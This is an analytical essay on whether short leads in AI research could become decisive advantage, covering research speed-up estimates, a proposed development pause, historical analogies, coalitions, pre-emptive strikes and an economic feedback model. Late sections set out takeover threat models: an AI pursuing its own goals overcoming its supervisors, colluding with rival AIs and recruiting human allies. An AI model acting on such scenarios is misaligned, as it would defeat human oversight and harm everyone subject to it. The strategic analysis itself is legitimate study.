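Short leads lose the largest share of their value in a gradual speed-up. A two-month lead keeps less than a fifth of its basic value, while an 18-month lead keeps 70%. Theft would be worse for the leader than a steady leak. A rival that stole the finished system and got it running within a month would be at most a month behind, however long its original delay.

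Third, the model uses the same *k* for both sides, although the side with more chips should gain more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a rough formula in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so quadrupling one only doubles the speed of discovery. On that formula, American companies' fourteenfold lead in chips over Chinese companies would make their research 3.7 times as fast, other things equal. If both sides had crossed the threshold and the Americans were progressing at ten times the old pace, the Chinese would be progressing at 2.7 times the old pace. The gap would widen by more than seven months of old-pace progress every month, unless copying closed it.

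If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a 1.4-fold lead in chips, like OpenAI's over Anthropic in December 2025, would make research only 1.2 times as fast. But the square root may understate the gain in the period that matters most. Once AI does the research, extra chips can run both more AI workers and more experiments, so research speed could rise almost in proportion to compute.

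### How much AI already speeds up research

The best estimate of *k* so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

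In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert those figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They work with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

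At *k* = 1.7, a two-month lead becomes 3.4 months of progress at the old pace, and a six-month lead becomes about ten. Neither looks decisive, and the leader's speed advantage over its rivals is even smaller, because they have AI assistants too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

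A company's progress rises much less than its researchers' productivity. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Because experiments also need compute, researchers' work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, which she puts at fourfold to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelvefold.

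*k* = 10 looks very demanding by the same arithmetic. Methods would have to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast as before, and labour would have to speed up 200- to 360-fold, even if ideas did not become harder to find. Millions of tireless AI researchers might manage that, but the need to run experiments could hold them back. Cotra nevertheless thinks a simple extrapolation of the current acceleration points to superintelligence within a year, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next.

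There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 1.7. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Lorica notes that the estimated total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on METR's report, and they could not determine why their earlier model had failed.

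AI agents' help is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many bottlenecks.

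### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January.

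A wait of two to three months is as long as many of the leads in this field. A company that waited alone would probably lose first place, since its American rivals are almost level with it. If every American company waited and Chinese companies did not, an American lead of three to seven months would shrink to zero to five months. In the basic model with *k* = 10, a six-month lead produces a 60-month gap. A 90-day wait would cut that gap to 30 months, and a second 90-day wait would eliminate it.

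Those drawbacks apply if Chinese developers are only months from the threshold. They may need longer, because AI-driven research requires far more chips than matching an American model on a test. The wait also makes it harder for any one American company to get far ahead of the others in secret, which is an advantage for anyone worried about a company or an AI system taking control. But if developers sell the new model during the wait, followers can train on its answers, so pausing only internal use could help them catch up.

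### Superior technology is not yet dominance

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That is 49 months, compared with the 29-month lead American companies have over Chinese ones in AI chips. The United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world, and the monopoly did not even prevent the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

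Contributors to the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary disagree about whether the United States could have used its early lead in nuclear weapons to dominate the world. One thinks it could have, by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its factories, and that American bombers would have had to get past its air defences. By US government figures, the American stockpile was only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, so the lead in designing the bomb was worth little until the country had produced many more.

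The United States also lacked the will to use its advantage. It instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. One contributor suggests that the American government would have rejected a gamble with a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI with different goals might accept it.

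In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but better sensors, guided weapons and aircraft helped the coalition win the ground war in 100 hours.

The comparison is good evidence that a moderate technological advantage can produce a one-sided battle, but weaker evidence about domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to threaten the United States with, and the coalition had already manufactured its equipment and spent months moving it into place. Winning battles is also easier than governing afterwards. The United States quickly overthrew the Taliban in 2001, when many of Afghanistan's heavy weapons dated from the 1980s, but the Taliban returned to power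 after twenty years of war.

To gain a decisive advantage over China or Russia, the leader would therefore have to neutralise their nuclear forces before they fired, or convince their governments that it could. Better conventional weapons alone would not achieve this. Superintelligent AI might eventually make it possible, for instance by tracking submarines or disabling command systems, but a few years of ordinary AI progress would not clearly be enough.

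### Coalitions and early attacks

Rivals can pool their resources before the leader is ready. In December 2025 the second and third developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together used about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, the first, so an alliance between them would have taken the lead.

Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would form in time. He argued that AI research is harder to share than trade because it depends on a few talented people who talk to one another in person. A coalition large enough to matter would also struggle to keep secrets from the leader, which could use the coalition's discoveries while hiding its own. A coalition that did succeed would be a new leading project that could itself dominate everyone else. Christiano expected a much looser arrangement, a world economy in which companies sell one another access to their technology. The leader would have to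 pay to join, and it would have to sell something to afford that.

Christiano's version looks more like the industry in 2026, in which developers rent chips from competitors and most sell access to their models.

Coalitions would be much less effective against the United States as a whole. Even if everyone else pooled all their AI compute, they would have less than half as much as the five largest American owners. They would need other strengths, such as control of supplies that chip factories depend on.

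The other response is to attack first. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. A government that expected a rival's AI to become unstoppable within six months would have a similar motive, and large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Sabotage or a cyberattack would be less dangerous than an airstrike, but either could start a war between nuclear powers.

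The threat of an early attack makes a decisive advantage harder to obtain, because the leader has to survive until its takeoff is complete. But it also gives the leader a reason to hide its progress and act as soon as it can. Small leads may therefore be more dangerous than they look, since both sides could believe they had only a few months to act.

### How a lead could compound through the economy

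A temporary lead could also grow into dominance without a war. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead keeps growing and the follower can no longer restore the balance. This advantage doesn't by itself allow the leader to command anyone.

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware. Three kinds of feedback can widen them:

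- **Self-improving research.** Better AI speeds up work on the next AI, so the gap in quality grows by itself.
- **Learning from use.** A bloc that deploys more AI collects more experience, improves its AI and can then deploy still more.
- **Reinvested income.** Better AI raises income, which pays for more chips, which allow more deployment and more learning.

Each kind of feedback has to outrun the forces that normally close gaps, such as imitation. For learning from use, the condition is

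*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z.

Here *β* is how strongly deployment improves the technology, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The two *λ* terms, both negative, are the rates at which the gaps in quality and deployment would otherwise shrink. If both gaps would otherwise shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows, as long as the leader has enough hardware.

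Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameters, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The ranges in the table cover economies in which investment adjusts quickly or slowly.

| Head start | Runs in which the lead faded | Runs with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% to 24% | 39% to 46% |
| 6 months | 20% to 22% | 45% to 53% |
| 12 months | 20% to 21% | 46% to 57% |
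| 24 months | 20% to 22% | 58% to 62% |

In the remaining runs, the system favoured the leader, but the income gap stayed below a hundredfold. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on whether the lead faded. This is mostly because, in the equations, the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the initial gap determines whether gaps grow.

The percentages depend even more on the assumed growth rate of the quality gap, which Sytsma draws uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The rate is positive in five-eighths of the runs, so in those runs the gap reinforces itself from the start. About 78% of them should have ended in a hundredfold income gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The model is therefore much more useful for showing what follows from self-improving research than for estimating how likely such research is.

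The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that only the leader has automated research, that it makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With the 1.7-fold speed-up estimated for Anthropic, the same formula gives about 0.12.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's own summary of the report, gives a median of about 10 years to a hundredfold gap with self-improving research and 14.5 years without it. The follower would have time to respond, though what works depends on what is causing the gap. Sytsma tested strong measures against the leader's research and hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving research, but in only 12% of cases with it. The model leaves out alliances, wars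 and loss of control over AI, so it can't be used to predict whether the richer bloc would end up ruling the other.

### A company, a state or an AI system

A company has the weakest path to dominance. It usually leads its nearest rival by less than a few months, its staff can move to competitors, and it has no army. Its own government can tax it, regulate it or take it over. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to begin seizing the world's resources without serious consequences.

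Kokotajlo imagined a subtler route in which a company gains control of a government through lobbying and activism, much of it done by better AI. The company would not need to be stronger than the state, but politicians and officials would have to accept its help, or fail to notice what it was doing, for long enough. A lead of a few months might be enough if the company already had close ties to the government. Benchmark scores would be a poor guide to that danger.

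A state already has armed forces, can tax its whole economy and can make its companies cooperate. The United States also has the only compute lead measured in years. A state is therefore the most likely of the three to turn superior AI into military power, and Christiano's partial agreement with Kokotajlo applies here. The main obstacles are nuclear deterrence, attacks before the AI is ready, and theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. China would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

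For an AI system acting on its own goals, the gap between first and second place matters much less. Such a system would start inside a leading developer, with access to its chips, and would first have to overcome the people supervising it. A close rival offers limited protection, because if the rival's AI also has goals its developers did not intend, the two systems might cooperate. Kokotajlo came to consider a joint takeover by several AI systems more plausible than a victory by the single leading project.

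The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a common comparison in this debate. A few hundred Spaniards overthrew much larger empires, but they relied on local allies and on diseases that killed huge numbers of people. Kokotajlo argued that an AI could also recruit human allies, advise one side in a conflict and emerge in charge. The comparison suggests that a system could win without most of the world's compute, but not how capable it would have to be. The situations also differ because governments and companies are already watching for AI systems that escape control, whereas Cortés's opponents had never met anyone like him.

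### What could break the pattern of short leads

If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had combined their compute in December 2025, they would have had more than four times as much as Meta's AI lab, the next largest user. If compute grows fourfold each year, that is a lead of about 13 months. A government could force such a merger during a crisis, or the companies could agree to one.

If the American government took control of all the compute the five largest companies own, it would have nearly three times as much as Google, the largest single owner. It would not need to move the chips, because a different developer can take over an existing data centre, as Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 illustrates.

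A developer that earns more can buy more chips, build better AI and earn more again. If one developer's compute quadrupled each year and its rival's tripled, the first would go from equal compute to twice its rival's in 2.4 years. Several developers have been growing quickly at once, so compounding revenue has not yet produced a runaway leader. A runaway leader becomes more likely if customers settle on one company or if investors stop funding the others.

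If leaders stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer train on those models' answers, and the predicted Chinese lag might double to 14 months. A state could afford the lost revenue, but a company with enormous compute bills would find it difficult. The company could instead use its strongest model for research and sell a weaker one. Outsiders would then see only the weaker model, so developers could appear close even after one had pulled ahead.
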